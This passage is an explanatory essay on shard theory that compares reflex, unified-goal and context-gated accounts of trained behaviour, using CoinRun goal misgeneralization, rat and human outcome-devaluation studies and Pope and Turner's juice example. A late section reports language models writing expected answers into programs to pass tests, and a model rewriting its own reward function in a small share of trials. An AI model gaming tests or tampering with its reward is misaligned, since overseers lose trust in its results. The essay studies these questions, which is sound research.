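# Shard theory's context-triggered values: between reflex and unified goal

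## Reflexes, goals and the proposal in between

Shard theory is the hypothesis that training by reward leaves a learning system with many separate learned values, or shards, each of which influences decisions only in some situations. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022, first as an account of people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, describes shards as influences on decision-making that past rewards formed and that context activates. The overview *Shard Theory* also applies the idea to artificial learners. The theory competes with two simpler views, one that trained behaviour is a collection of reflexes and the other that it serves one goal in every situation.

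It can be hard to tell whether a trained network is acting on reflexes or pursuing a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to play a video game called CoinRun. The character starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and scores only by touching a coin, which earns 10 points. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the network became good at reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the character mostly ran past it to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

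An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. In CoinRun, the policy chooses a button based on the pixels on the screen. *Reward* is a number that the designers attach to events, such as the 10 points. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy over many attempts so that actions that led to reward become more likely. In a neural network, it does this by changing the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. The weights usually stay fixed after training. The finished CoinRun network plays from the pixels alone, and the points affect its play only through the changes they caused in its weights during training. Those changes may or may not produce good play in situations unlike the training levels.

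The agent may have skipped the coin for one of three reasons. The network may link images to buttons, so that the agent presses right on open floor and jumps when a gap or an enemy is ahead. Or the agent may have a goal, to get as far right as possible, which it pursues in every level and which jumping serves. Or it may have picked up more than one aim, such as reaching coins and reaching the far end, with the influence of each depending on what is on the screen. The third reading has slight support, because Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a player who couldn't see coins would miss them, and their agent missed them less often. The coin still had some influence, though a crude reflex toward coin-like pixels would explain that too.

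The training levels cannot show why the agent goes right, because the coin, the wall and the right-hand end are all in the same place. Langosco and colleagues also made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. This is evidence that the wall was not its target. It doesn't distinguish an agent that just keeps pressing the button to move right from one that seeks the far right, since both would go through.

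Psychologists met the same puzzle in the 1940s with rats that had learned where to find food in a maze. Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning* that Edward Tolman and his colleagues saw three possible explanations: the rat follows paths with certain marks, turns right at the junction, or heads for the place where the food is. All three would lead it to the food. A more recent example comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), in which a language model agent moved around a grid and succeeded every time it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. Yet keys that opened nothing also affected its behaviour, perhaps because its training had tied keys to progress in games. Success at the task does not show whether the agent treats the key as a cue, a means to the goal, or something to pursue for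 its own sake.

### Two questions about any trained behaviour

These cases mix two separate questions: whether the action depends on its expected result, and whether the aim, if any, stays the same across contexts.

A *reflex* here is a learned link from a cue to an action that operates regardless of what the action will bring about. Psychologists call it a *habit* when repetition or reward has produced the link. *Outcome-steering* instead means choosing actions by their predicted results, so the action changes when a different one is needed to reach the same result. This requires some kind of *world model*, an internal representation of the surroundings and of what actions lead to. Both reflexes and outcome-steering can produce the same movement.

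*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if it learned that its actions affect the world differently. Its example is a mouse in the middle one of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, these two chances swap. A mouse that chooses by outcomes and knows about the ice will now choose left, because it will probably slip to the right. A mouse with a reflex for going right will still choose right, and its chance of getting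 the cheese will fall to 0.30.

The words "and knows about the ice" matter because a mouse that cannot find out about the change will fail to adjust however clever it is, so its failure is no evidence of a reflex. Trained networks are harder to classify. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the process of training a network is an agent, since training in a changed world would yield a different policy. The finished policy in general is not an agent, because its weights no longer change. They say the same of a thermostat wired to a heater that has begun to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. Shard theory needs more from the finished network, which must be able to detect from its inputs that the route has changed, and act on that, while its weights stay fixed. A network with a good enough world model could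 do this, but someone has to show that a given network does.

It is easy to misjudge which contexts trigger a value. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a grid where it gained 1 point for an apple and lost 1 for colliding with a monster. A shield protected it from one monster and then broke. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps and monsters were nearly always present, so the agent would have scored well whether it wanted shields at all times or only while monsters were around. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster early on, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Shah and colleagues place its aim somewhere between wanting shields at all times and wanting them only while monsters are around.

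Even if the agent had ignored shields once the monsters were gone, that would not have shown that its values depend on context. An agent that cares only about getting apples and avoiding collisions has reason to fetch shields only when there are monsters. It has a *unified goal*, a single ranking of outcomes that governs its choices in every context, and such a goal is compatible with behaviour that varies a great deal.

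In context *c*, an outcome-steering agent picks the action *a* with the largest sum of P(*o* | *a*, *c*) × V(*o*, *c*) over the possible outcomes *o*. P is the world model's estimate of how likely the action is to lead to the outcome, and V is how much the outcome counts. With a unified goal, V is the same in every context, so behaviour varies only through P. When V changes with context, the value is subject to *gating*. A reflex uses neither P nor V, because the cue leads straight to the action. "Context" here means the inputs that reach a computation inside the agent, which may differ from the situation outside. For example, a monster that never appears in the agent's input is not part of its context, though a convincing picture of one may be.

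Shard theory's distinctive claim is that training produces some shards that choose actions by their expected results, but whose aims don't hold across contexts. The claim allows other shards to be little more than reflexes, so finding a few reflexes doesn't refute it.

Agents that combine habits with planning are even harder to classify. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, built a simulated person with a store of habits, a planner that uses a world model to predict the outcome of each action, and an arbiter that combines the two. The arbiter scores each candidate action by a weighted sum of the planner's estimate and the strength of the habit, and stress or fatigue shifts weight toward the habit. The simulated person therefore behaves differently in different states even when the planner's goal stays fixed. An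 outside observer could mistake it for an agent whose values switch on and off.

We can also give any agent a unified goal simply by writing the context into the outcome. An agent that seeks coins only near walls then has one constant goal, "coins near walls". *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that anything with inputs and outputs can be understood as if it were goal-directed, and that deciding whether it *meaningfully* has a goal requires a further standard, which somebody has to choose. The fit between a description and an agent's behavior is therefore very weak evidence for the description. An experiment can help decide between rival views if they are stated beforehand and predict different results.

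### Outcome devaluation

Animal psychologists use a standard experiment, *outcome devaluation*, to test whether an action depends on its expected result. After training an animal, they make the outcome worthless and check whether the animal stops the action that used to earn it.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) describe a clean version of this test in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. A mouse learns to press a lever for a sweet drink, chocolate for some mice and vanilla for others. It has tasted both flavours beforehand, so neither is new. On one test day, the mouse gets 45 minutes of unlimited access to the flavour it has been working for, enough to take away its appetite for that flavour in particular. Immediately afterwards, the lever returns for 10 minutes, but pressing it produces no drink or tone. On the other test day, the procedure is the same, except that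 the mouse fills up on the flavour it did not work for. It is just as full, but the drink it associates with the lever still appeals to it.

The measure is the number of presses on the first kind of day divided by the total across both days. A value near 0.5 means that the mouse presses as much for a drink it no longer wants as for one it does, which indicates a habit. A value well below 0.5 means that how much the mouse currently wants the drink affects its pressing. The drink is withheld during the test because the mouse could otherwise learn that the lever now yields something unappealing, and a drop in pressing would reflect that new learning. The result depended on how long the mice had trained.

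Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a trained machine, unlike a person, can be copied exactly. Researchers can therefore test one copy with the outcome valued and an identical copy with it devalued, whereas they have to compare a mouse with itself on different days. Each copy's behavior is partly random, so the comparison needs many trials. Devaluing the outcome is harder with a network than with a mouse. Feeding takes away a mouse's appetite for chocolate, but the CoinRun network has no appetite to satisfy, and retraining it would replace the policy under study.

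If an animal presses the lever less after the outcome is devalued, that outcome was guiding its behavior in that cage on that day. The result doesn't show whether the same outcome would guide its choices elsewhere, so it is compatible with both shard theory and unified goals.

### Goal misgeneralization, and why the choice matters

The CoinRun agent has become a standard example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues an aim that matched the intended one only during training. Shah and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, using an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed the guide around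 the obstacles and kept losing points, whereas an idle agent would have scored about zero.

The faulty behaviour arose because more than one aim would have earned the reward during training, even though the designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted. Even a little variety in training can help, though somebody first has to think of what to vary. When 2% of CoinRun's training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent did much better at going for the coin in the test.

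Langosco and colleagues also test the idea formally. They compare how probable an agent's path is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents, one for each possible reward, and under a mixture of "devices", which are policies with no goal behind them. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was goal-seeking when it reliably went to the goal's old location. The probability was 0.0674 for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a different square. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define. Shah and colleagues require no internal representation of a goal, only behaviour that amounts to doing some other task well. "Goal misgeneralization" is thus a label for behaviour, and one can apply it to the CoinRun agent without deciding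 which of the three explanations is true.

The explanation matters because it changes what we should expect the network to do in new levels. In a CoinRun level where the only way to the far right began with a detour to the left, a network that merely presses right on open floor would run into a dead end and stay there. A network with a fixed aim of getting as far right as possible would take the detour if its world model were good enough to find it. If a network's aims vary with context, its path would depend on which of them the screen activated, and a coin in view might change that path.

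Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that they look inside networks because tests of behaviour can mislead, and because knowing a system's goals should help to predict what it does in novel contexts. The three views also suggest different worries. A collection of reflexes will often fail through incompetence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) observes that greater skill can make matters worse in a system that steers toward outcomes, because a better model of the world makes a planner with the wrong goal better at reaching it. If the system has just one such goal, its designers can learn something about every setting from a single revealing test. But if its values depend on context, it can behave well in a long series of tests and still hold a value that none of them activated.

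## The case for reflexes

The simplest account of the CoinRun agent is that training gave it only a large number of links from images to buttons. Edward Thorndike, an early experimenter on animal learning, described a mechanism that would produce such links. According to his *law of effect*, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and the action the animal took in it. The animal need not know what earned the reward, or expect another. The law is still an influential account of habits, as Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, though it can't explain everything animals do to get food.

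Basic reinforcement learning works in much the same way. A reward strengthens every action in the attempt that earned it, including actions that contributed nothing. These useless actions also occur in failed attempts, so their gains tend to cancel out over many attempts.

Links also take little computation to use. An agent with four possible actions that plans ten steps ahead has 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences to choose from, although a good planner can ignore most of them. An agent with links only has to do ten lookups, one for each situation it meets. If looking up actions earns as much reward as planning, training doesn't push the network toward planning.

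A large enough set of links between cues and actions can produce quite varied behaviour. Bao and colleagues built a simulated person whose habits come from 571 such pairs. The program rates how similar the current situation is to each habit's cue, from 0 to 1, and ignores habits below a threshold. It scores the others by (similarity − threshold) / (1 − threshold) × strength, and picks one with a probability proportional to its score. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.6 and only two habits pass it. If one has strength 0.9 and similarity 0.8, it scores 0.45. If the other has strength 0.4 and similarity 0.9, it scores 0.30, so the person does the first 60% of the time. The program illustrates the idea but isn't evidence for it, because the pairs came from published research on human habits rather than from training by reward.

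### A chain, link by link

Links can also look like a plan when each action produces the cue for the next. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* uses the example of a regular tea drinker. As a chain of reflexes, the routine might go like this:

1. An empty teapot triggers putting in a teabag.
2. A pot with a dry teabag, next to a hot kettle, triggers pouring in the water.
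3. A full pot triggers pouring tea into the cup.

None of the three links contains anything about having tea, even though an onlooker would say that the person put the teabag in the pot to have tea. Reward can build the chain backward, starting with the last link. Drinking the tea strengthens the third link, and once a full pot reliably leads to a drink, getting a full pot can itself act as a reward and strengthen the second.

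The chain of reflexes fails if the person stops liking tea, because an empty pot will still trigger it. It also fails if the kettle breaks and the only hot water comes from a tap across the room. Someone who wants tea and knows about the tap will walk over to it. But the chain has no reflex for a pot with a dry teabag and a cold kettle, so a person acting only on the chain will stop, or pour in cold water because the kettle looks much the same as usual. More training could add a reflex for using the tap, but the next obstacle would need another.

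If someone takes the pot away after the first step, the cue for pouring is missing and the chain stops. A *stored sequence*, which performs its actions without checking their results, would pour hot water onto the table.

### Rats that keep pressing

The classic evidence for such links comes from outcome devaluation in rats. *Contextual Control Of Instrumental Actions And Habits Following Retroactive Interference* (Steinfeld, 2019) summarises experiments that Adams published in 1982. Rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with the lever out of reach, they got pellets followed by an injection that made them nauseous, until they refused to eat the pellets. When the lever came back, it no longer produced anything. The aversion reduced pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets in training, but had no effect in rats that had earned 500.

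Anthony Dickinson suggested that rats lose track of what pressing a lever achieves once they press at a steady rate, because they no longer see the supply of pellets rise and fall with their effort. This would explain a result he reported with Nicholas and Adams in 1983. Some rats earned a pellet after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brought more food. Others earned one for the first press after a certain time, so pressing faster brought little extra. After the same moderate amount of training, only the second group pressed out of habit.

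Early training is a problem for the view that reward produces only reflexes. Adams's rats at first pressed for the pellet, and mice that Manusky and colleagues trained for a limited time also pressed significantly less for a drink when they had just drunk their fill of it. If reward only strengthened links, devaluation should not have affected either group. The pattern is not entirely consistent, though. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes rats that ignored devaluation after 2 or 8 sessions, responded to it after 16 and ignored it again after 31.

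The amount of training doesn't determine whether a habit forms either. In one of Bouton's experiments, rats could earn pellets by pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less when the pellets were devalued, whereas about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when pressing is rewarded throughout the session. About half the tones had passed without a pellet. When his group made sure every tone brought at least one, the rats did form a habit. Bouton's explanation is that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

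### Five failures with people

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2022) argue, from research in several fields, that a context in which people have often been rewarded for a response brings that response to mind directly, whatever their current goals. Such habits are surprisingly hard to create in the laboratory. By 2018 only one experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had found that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation of the reward. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failed attempts to produce the effect.

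In the first experiment, people pressed a foot pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist on the same side. The experimenters then disconnected one electrode and told them which one. On average, people cut their responses by 74% on the disconnected side and by 2% on the other, and the length of training made no significant difference. The other experiments replaced the shocks with unpleasant noises, pictures of coins, or snacks that people ate until they wanted no more.

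| Task | People | Brief training | Extended training | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | 1.77 |
| Avoiding noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.71 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | 4.04 |
| Earning snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
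| Earning snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

The Bayes factor measures the evidence that extra training made no difference to the effect of devaluation, and values below 1 favour a difference. The first two experiments provide almost no evidence either way, while the other three provide moderate evidence against the idea that extra training mattered. The snack experiments closely copied Tricomi's procedure. Participants kept pressing to some extent for the snack they had tired of, which may have been habit, but they did so no more after three days of training than after one.

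Three days may be too short, since people in one diary study took 66 days on average to form a habit. Tricomi's volunteers also lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to think about what they were doing. Bouton suggests that the training did create habits and that something in the procedure then switched them off.

Later results are mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, from 2023, describes a phone game in which longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players were more likely to remain sensitive, even though they had more practice and more rewards. A task in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* produced inflexible responding within about an hour, but the researchers had to exclude 30% to 50% of participants. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction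 in humans*, from 2025, reports no sign of habit in experiments that weakened the connection between response and reward. People evidently have reflexes, but repetition alone does not reliably override their knowledge of what an action is for.

### Stored sequences and sheer repetition

Devaluation tests may also miss habits that span several actions. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, tested this by having 15 people each play 270 rounds of a gambling game. In each round, players first pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines. Each key brought up its usual machine 70% of the time and the other machine otherwise. Players then pressed either key a second time, and won money or didn't.

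Suppose a player presses the left key, unexpectedly gets the machine that usually follows the right key, and wins. A player who plans will press right next time to get that machine again, while one who just repeats winning actions will press left. The players' choices showed a mixture of both strategies. But when players had won and repeated their first press, they also tended to repeat the second, even if a different machine had come up. If the second press had been a separate response to the machine on the screen, a win on one machine should not have carried over to the other in this way. Dezfouli and Balleine conclude that players had stored the two presses as a unit.

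This gives the reflex view only limited support, because in Dezfouli and Balleine's account a goal-directed process still decides which sequence to start. A person can choose to have tea because she wants it, then carry out the steps of making it by habit. *Hierarchical Action Control* describes the results of the individual steps as "invisible to the decision-maker", who evaluates only the sequence as a whole.

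Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed a more radical account in 2019, in which habits grow through repetition alone. Each time an animal takes an action in a situation, the link between them moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance toward full strength, whether or not a reward follows. If the fraction is a tenth, 20 repetitions bring a link from zero to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88% of full strength. Reward matters only because it leads the animal to repeat the action. Schulz and Scheuber point out that, in the tests they propose for machines, this account predicts the same results as the theory that excessive habits override goals. The difference could still matter for artificial networks, because training by reward strengthens actions according to the reward they bring, while training a network to imitate examples strengthens whatever the examples repeat.

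### When the rat changes boxes

Steinfeld and Bouton (2021), in *Renewal of goal direction with a context change after habit learning*, found that after overtraining had made a rat's lever press a habit in one box, the press depended on its outcome again in another box. If an overtrained press were just a link from cue to action, it should not depend on its outcome in any box.

Steinfeld's thesis describes experiments of the same design, using boxes that differed in smell, floor and other features. Sixteen rats pressed a lever for pellets in box A for 3 sessions and then in box B for 12, which is usually enough to form a habit. Half of them then learned to associate the pellets with nausea, in both boxes. The other half received the same pellets and injections at separate times, so they still liked the pellets. The rats with the aversion pressed significantly less than the others in box A,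 but the two groups did not differ significantly in box B. In a second experiment with 48 rats, those with the aversion again pressed significantly less in box A, and also in a third box, C, where the rats had never had a lever to press before the test.

A reflex account can explain why rats press a lever less in a different box, where part of the usual cue is missing. But the missing cue should reduce pressing equally in all the rats, and those that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than those that hadn't. Bouton proposes that the rat keeps two memories, one linking the box to the press and one linking the press to the pellet, and that the first suppresses the second only in the box where the habit formed.

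The statistics are weaker than this summary suggests. In both experiments, devaluation had a significant effect outside box B and no significant effect inside it, but the difference between boxes was not significant in either experiment. In an earlier experiment by Thrailkill and Bouton, a habit also weakened in a new box without becoming sensitive to the outcome. But Bouton reports that an unexpected meal of a different food just before the test also restored rats' sensitivity, so the conclusion does not depend on changing boxes alone. De Wit and colleagues cite a comparable result in people. Those who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but not in a meeting room.

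Context can also make behavior more habitual. *Contexts Paired with Junk Food Impair Goal-Directed Behavior in Rats* reports that being in a box where they had earlier eaten junk food made rats' lever pressing more habitual. The rats had learned to press in a different box, so reward could not have linked the junk-food box to the lever.

All this counts against a pure reflex view, but it is not yet evidence for values that switch on and off. Steinfeld's rats refused the pellets in every box, so their dislike of the pellets stayed the same. Context changed whether that dislike affected their pressing.

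### What to expect of a trained network

If a trained network is a collection of reflexes, telling it that an outcome has become worthless should not change its behaviour, unless it was trained to respond to such messages. When the usual route to a reward stops working, the network should keep trying it or flounder. It should perform well in situations close to its training and unpredictably elsewhere, and training that fixes one failure should do little to prevent others. Some critics object that shard theory merely restates this view.

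The animal results apply only loosely to neural networks. Rats have partly separate brain circuits for habits and for goal-directed actions, while a network starts training without that division. Schulz and Scheuber suggest training one copy of an agent briefly and another at length, then devaluing the outcome for both. If habits build up as they did in Adams's rats, only the copy trained longer will ignore the devaluation, but if the agent has only ever had reflexes, both copies will.

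The reflex view has the most trouble explaining a network that finds a new route on its first attempt. Its defenders can reply that a cue may be abstract. A network might compute from the image that the exit is up and to the left, and a single link from that cue to a direction of movement would work in many mazes without planning. The link fails when the route to the exit first leads away from it. Defenders could then say that the cue is itself a prediction, such as "going right will open a path to the exit", but then the network is choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, and the reflex view was meant to explain behavior without that.

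## The case for values that switch on in context

Pope and Turner accept that trained behaviour starts as reflexes. They argue that some of these reflexes develop into ways of choosing actions by their results, but stay tied to the kinds of situation in which reward strengthened them.

Shard theory began as an account of human values. It assumes that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts life with largely random connections, that it learns to predict what it is about to sense without needing reward, and that it also learns from reward. On this view, genes supply the reward circuits, the learning rules and a few innate reactions, and a person has to learn everything else she values.

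The first assumption is open to dispute. Twin studies attribute part of the variation in political attitudes to genes, which seems surprising if people learn their values from scratch. Defenders of the theory reply that mathematical ability is also heritable, even though evolution is very unlikely to have hardwired algebra, so genes may only affect how well certain brain regions learn. The dispute matters less for artificial networks because their designers start them with random weights.

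### From grabbing juice to planning for it

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value juice. Her genes have given her a circuit that delivers reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to pick up a nearby pouch of juice and takes a sip, and the reward strengthens whatever in her brain led to the sip. After enough repetitions she has a reflex such as "if there is a juice pouch in the middle of my view, move my arm toward it". A pouch behind her has no effect on what she does, because nothing in her brain represents it.

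Meanwhile she has been learning to predict what she will see and feel, which gives her a rough world model that includes things out of sight. Suppose it represents a juice pouch behind her, and she happens to turn round. Seeing the pouch triggers her old grabbing reflex, and she gets her sugar. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing, since both led to the sip. From then on she is more likely to turn round when her world model places juice behind her.

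That is more flexible than grabbing at what she sees, but it can still be a reflex, cued by an item in her world model. By learning to predict her senses, the baby has also learned what her own movements do, so reward can now strengthen a different kind of rule, such as "if a movement will bring a juice pouch into view, make that movement". This rule leaves the choice of movement open. Suppose she sits in a swivel seat that turns right when she leans left. With only the earlier rule, she would lean the way she always has, but the new rule would have her lean whichever way brings the juice round, once she has learned how the seat moves. She is now choosing by predicted results, though only one step ahead, and Pope and Turner think that reward builds a crude planner out of such rules.

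This story is appealing because training never has to install a goal. Each step needs only ordinary reinforcement, a world model and a lucky first try. But it is a thought experiment, and it doesn't establish that babies or networks develop this way. It also depends heavily on the world model. The overview *Shard Theory* argues that reward alone provides too little information to make a network very capable in a complex environment, so the most intelligent systems will also need training in prediction. If the overview is right, a network that learned from reward alone, as the CoinRun network did, may get no further than the early stages of the juice story.

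### What counts as a shard

Learned influences on decisions belong to the same *shard* when they arose from similar past rewards. The baby's juice-shard consists of all the influences that sugar from juice has strengthened: reaching for a pouch, turning round for one, and choosing movements that will bring one into view. Each of these is a *subshard*, a part of the shard with its own activation condition. The baby reaches only when a pouch is in view, but it can turn round for a pouch that is only in its world model.

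A shard's context is whatever reaches it inside the agent, including memories. If the baby spends two afternoons in the same kitchen but remembers the pouch in the fridge on only one of them, the juice-shard is in a different context each time.

Pope and Turner expect a shard to be strongest in contexts like the ones where reward strengthened it. Turner suggests, for example, that you probably care more about your friend Bill when you can see him, because you learned to care about him mostly in his company. But someone who cared about Bill equally at all times would also do more for him when he was there to be helped, so the example isn't decisive.

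Shards can range in sophistication from a single if-then rule to a shard that uses the world model to plan. Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a thermostat or a bacterium is. A thermostat will bring a room back to 20 degrees from above or below, but it won't open the curtains to let in the sun if the heater breaks. The theory's distinctive claim, that some shards steer flexibly toward outcomes, may therefore be true of only a minority of them. A network of mostly thermostat-like shards would fit shard theory and the reflex view about equally well.

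*Shard Theory* uses the example of a baby who has learned to reach for bright red discs to explain how simple parts can combine. She screams, an adult brings a red lollipop close, and the sight of it triggers her reaching. The sugar then strengthens both the screaming and the reaching. This is a chain of reflexes like the tea drinker's, so the baby isn't yet steering toward an outcome. That begins with the predictions in the juice story.

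The lollipop example helps explain why training should leave many values instead of one. The overview supposes that the brain assigns credit crudely, perhaps by strengthening whatever has been active in the last 30 seconds and wasn't active just before that. One lollipop may then strengthen responses both to red discs and to the adult who brought it. Any response that regularly helps get sugar will keep some influence, and nothing in the process forces these responses to merge.

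By this reasoning, heading for the coin and heading for the far wall could both have gained influence in CoinRun. Training an artificial network assigns credit more precisely than the overview's rule, because it calculates how each weight affected the chosen actions. But even an exact calculation cannot favour one of two aims that lead to the same actions. The network may still learn only one of them, because once heading for the wall produces good play, heading for the coin adds little reward.

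### Why juice and not reward?

Pope and Turner think the baby will end up wanting juice itself rather than the reward, because credit goes to the computations that led to the sip. Those computations were about where the juice was and how to bring it into view. A thought like "this will set off my sugar circuit" played no part, so the reward didn't strengthen it. As a result, the juice-shard favours plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice, not a plan to stimulate the sugar circuit with a wire. In a reflective adult, the shard would count against the wire plan, since someone with such a wire would probably drink less juice.

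Turner argued more generally that trained agents do not usually become *reward optimizers*, meaning agents that reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot has just used, which early in training concern rubbish, bins and its own arm. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. It can predict that pressing the button itself would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish lying around, which is a bad outcome by its current values.

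As evidence from people, *Shard Theory* notes that most of us avoid heroin even though we know it would strongly trigger our reward circuits. It regards this as inexplicable if people pursue reward. But a person who wanted as much reward as possible over a lifetime might also avoid heroin, because addiction could leave her with less reward overall. Turner himself thinks that people care about reward to some extent. If most people had to choose between eating pizza without pleasure and having the pleasure without the pizza, he expects they would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry.

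A common objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal square, and that square is the only red thing it encounters, then training favours seeking the goal or red things as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for animals that spread their genes, but people mostly care about other things.

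This reply is less convincing when training covers many kinds of task. Seeking red things will not help an agent that also has to solve mazes and write sonnets, and reward may be the only thing common to success at all these tasks. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that training on a broad range of tasks could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward, while each task-specific value gained strength only in its own narrow context.

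He has since qualified the claim further. In 2023 he restricted it to methods that adjust the policy directly according to the reward each attempt earned, without planning with a learned model. One argument for the claim was that the rubbish robot knew nothing about reward early in training, so it had no thoughts about reward for the button to strengthen. Turner gave up this argument in 2025, because a language model has already learned about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins. That text also describes clever AIs as trying to get as much reward as they can, and the model may come to act the same way. Turner therefore considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022.

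Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself produce a system that values reward. To prove him wrong, a system would have to choose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself. He doesn't count cases where a model writes the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests, since the model may have been after a pass and not the reward. Language models often cheat in this way, but they tamper with the reward itself much less often. The AI company Anthropic tried to lead one of its models step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This gives Turner some support, though a model that valued reward might also leave the function alone if it rarely considered rewriting it.

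The juice argument undermines the idea that reward automatically becomes an agent's goal, but it leaves open whether a particular agent has come to value reward, either as one shard among several or as its only goal.

### Bidding for plans

Suppose the baby can see both a pouch of juice and a friendly adult. Her juice-shard pushes her to turn one way, and another shard, strengthened by earlier attention from adults, pushes her to turn the other. If the two took turns, she would swing back and forth and get neither. Pope and Turner expect training to discourage this, so something has to combine the shards' influences into one plan. They call this process *bidding*. A shard bids for a plan when it influences the planner in a way that has made similar plans more likely in the past.

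A bid may be very simple, and it doesn't require any part of the brain to represent a competition. If remembering the taste of juice has often led the baby to plans for getting juice, reward will have strengthened her tendency to recall that taste in similar situations, and recalling it is a bid.

Neuroscientists describe a similar arrangement in the lamprey, a primitive fish. One region of its brain specialises in tracking prey, another in fleeing predators, and so on. Each sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, more strongly when the surroundings make its behaviour more urgent. All the behaviours are off by default, and the striatum releases the one with the strongest signal. Unlike these regions, which compete over actions, Pope and Turner's shards compete over plans that the world model has evaluated.

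In the formula for an outcome-steering agent, *V* is how much an outcome counts. One simple way to include shards would be

V(*o*, *c*) = g₁(*c*) × v₁(*o*) + g₂(*c*) × v₂(*o*) + …

where each v is how strongly one shard favours the outcome *o*, and each g is how active that shard is in context *c*. If every g stays the same in all contexts, the agent has a unified goal, however many terms the sum contains. Shard theory requires the g's to change. Pope and Turner don't commit themselves to this formula or to any other, and the choice makes a real difference, as the following made-up bids illustrate.

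| Plan | Juice-shard | Adult-shard | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the juice | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Turn to the adult | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Get the adult to hand over the juice | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The same two shards can produce different behaviour depending on how the planner combines their bids. If it adds the bids up, the baby chooses a compromise and gets the adult to hand over the juice. If it carries out the winning shard's favourite plan, she grabs the juice or turns to the adult, and never chooses the compromise.

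*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) suggests how a network might settle the competition between shards. Each shard becomes active to the extent that the current state resembles states that led to reward in the past. The network then puts the activations through a function such as *softmax*, which raises *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each activation and divides by the total, so that the results add to 1. With activations of 2 and 1, the first shard gets 73% of the influence and the second 27%. If the first activation rises to 4, the first shard gets 95%. A moderate change in context can therefore give one shard nearly all the influence.

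Cooperation between shards is harder to explain under this scheme. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* speculates that the early parts of one circuit might also activate another, so that the two tend to be active together and perhaps eventually merge. If enough circuits merged, the result would look more like a single goal.

### Shards and subagents

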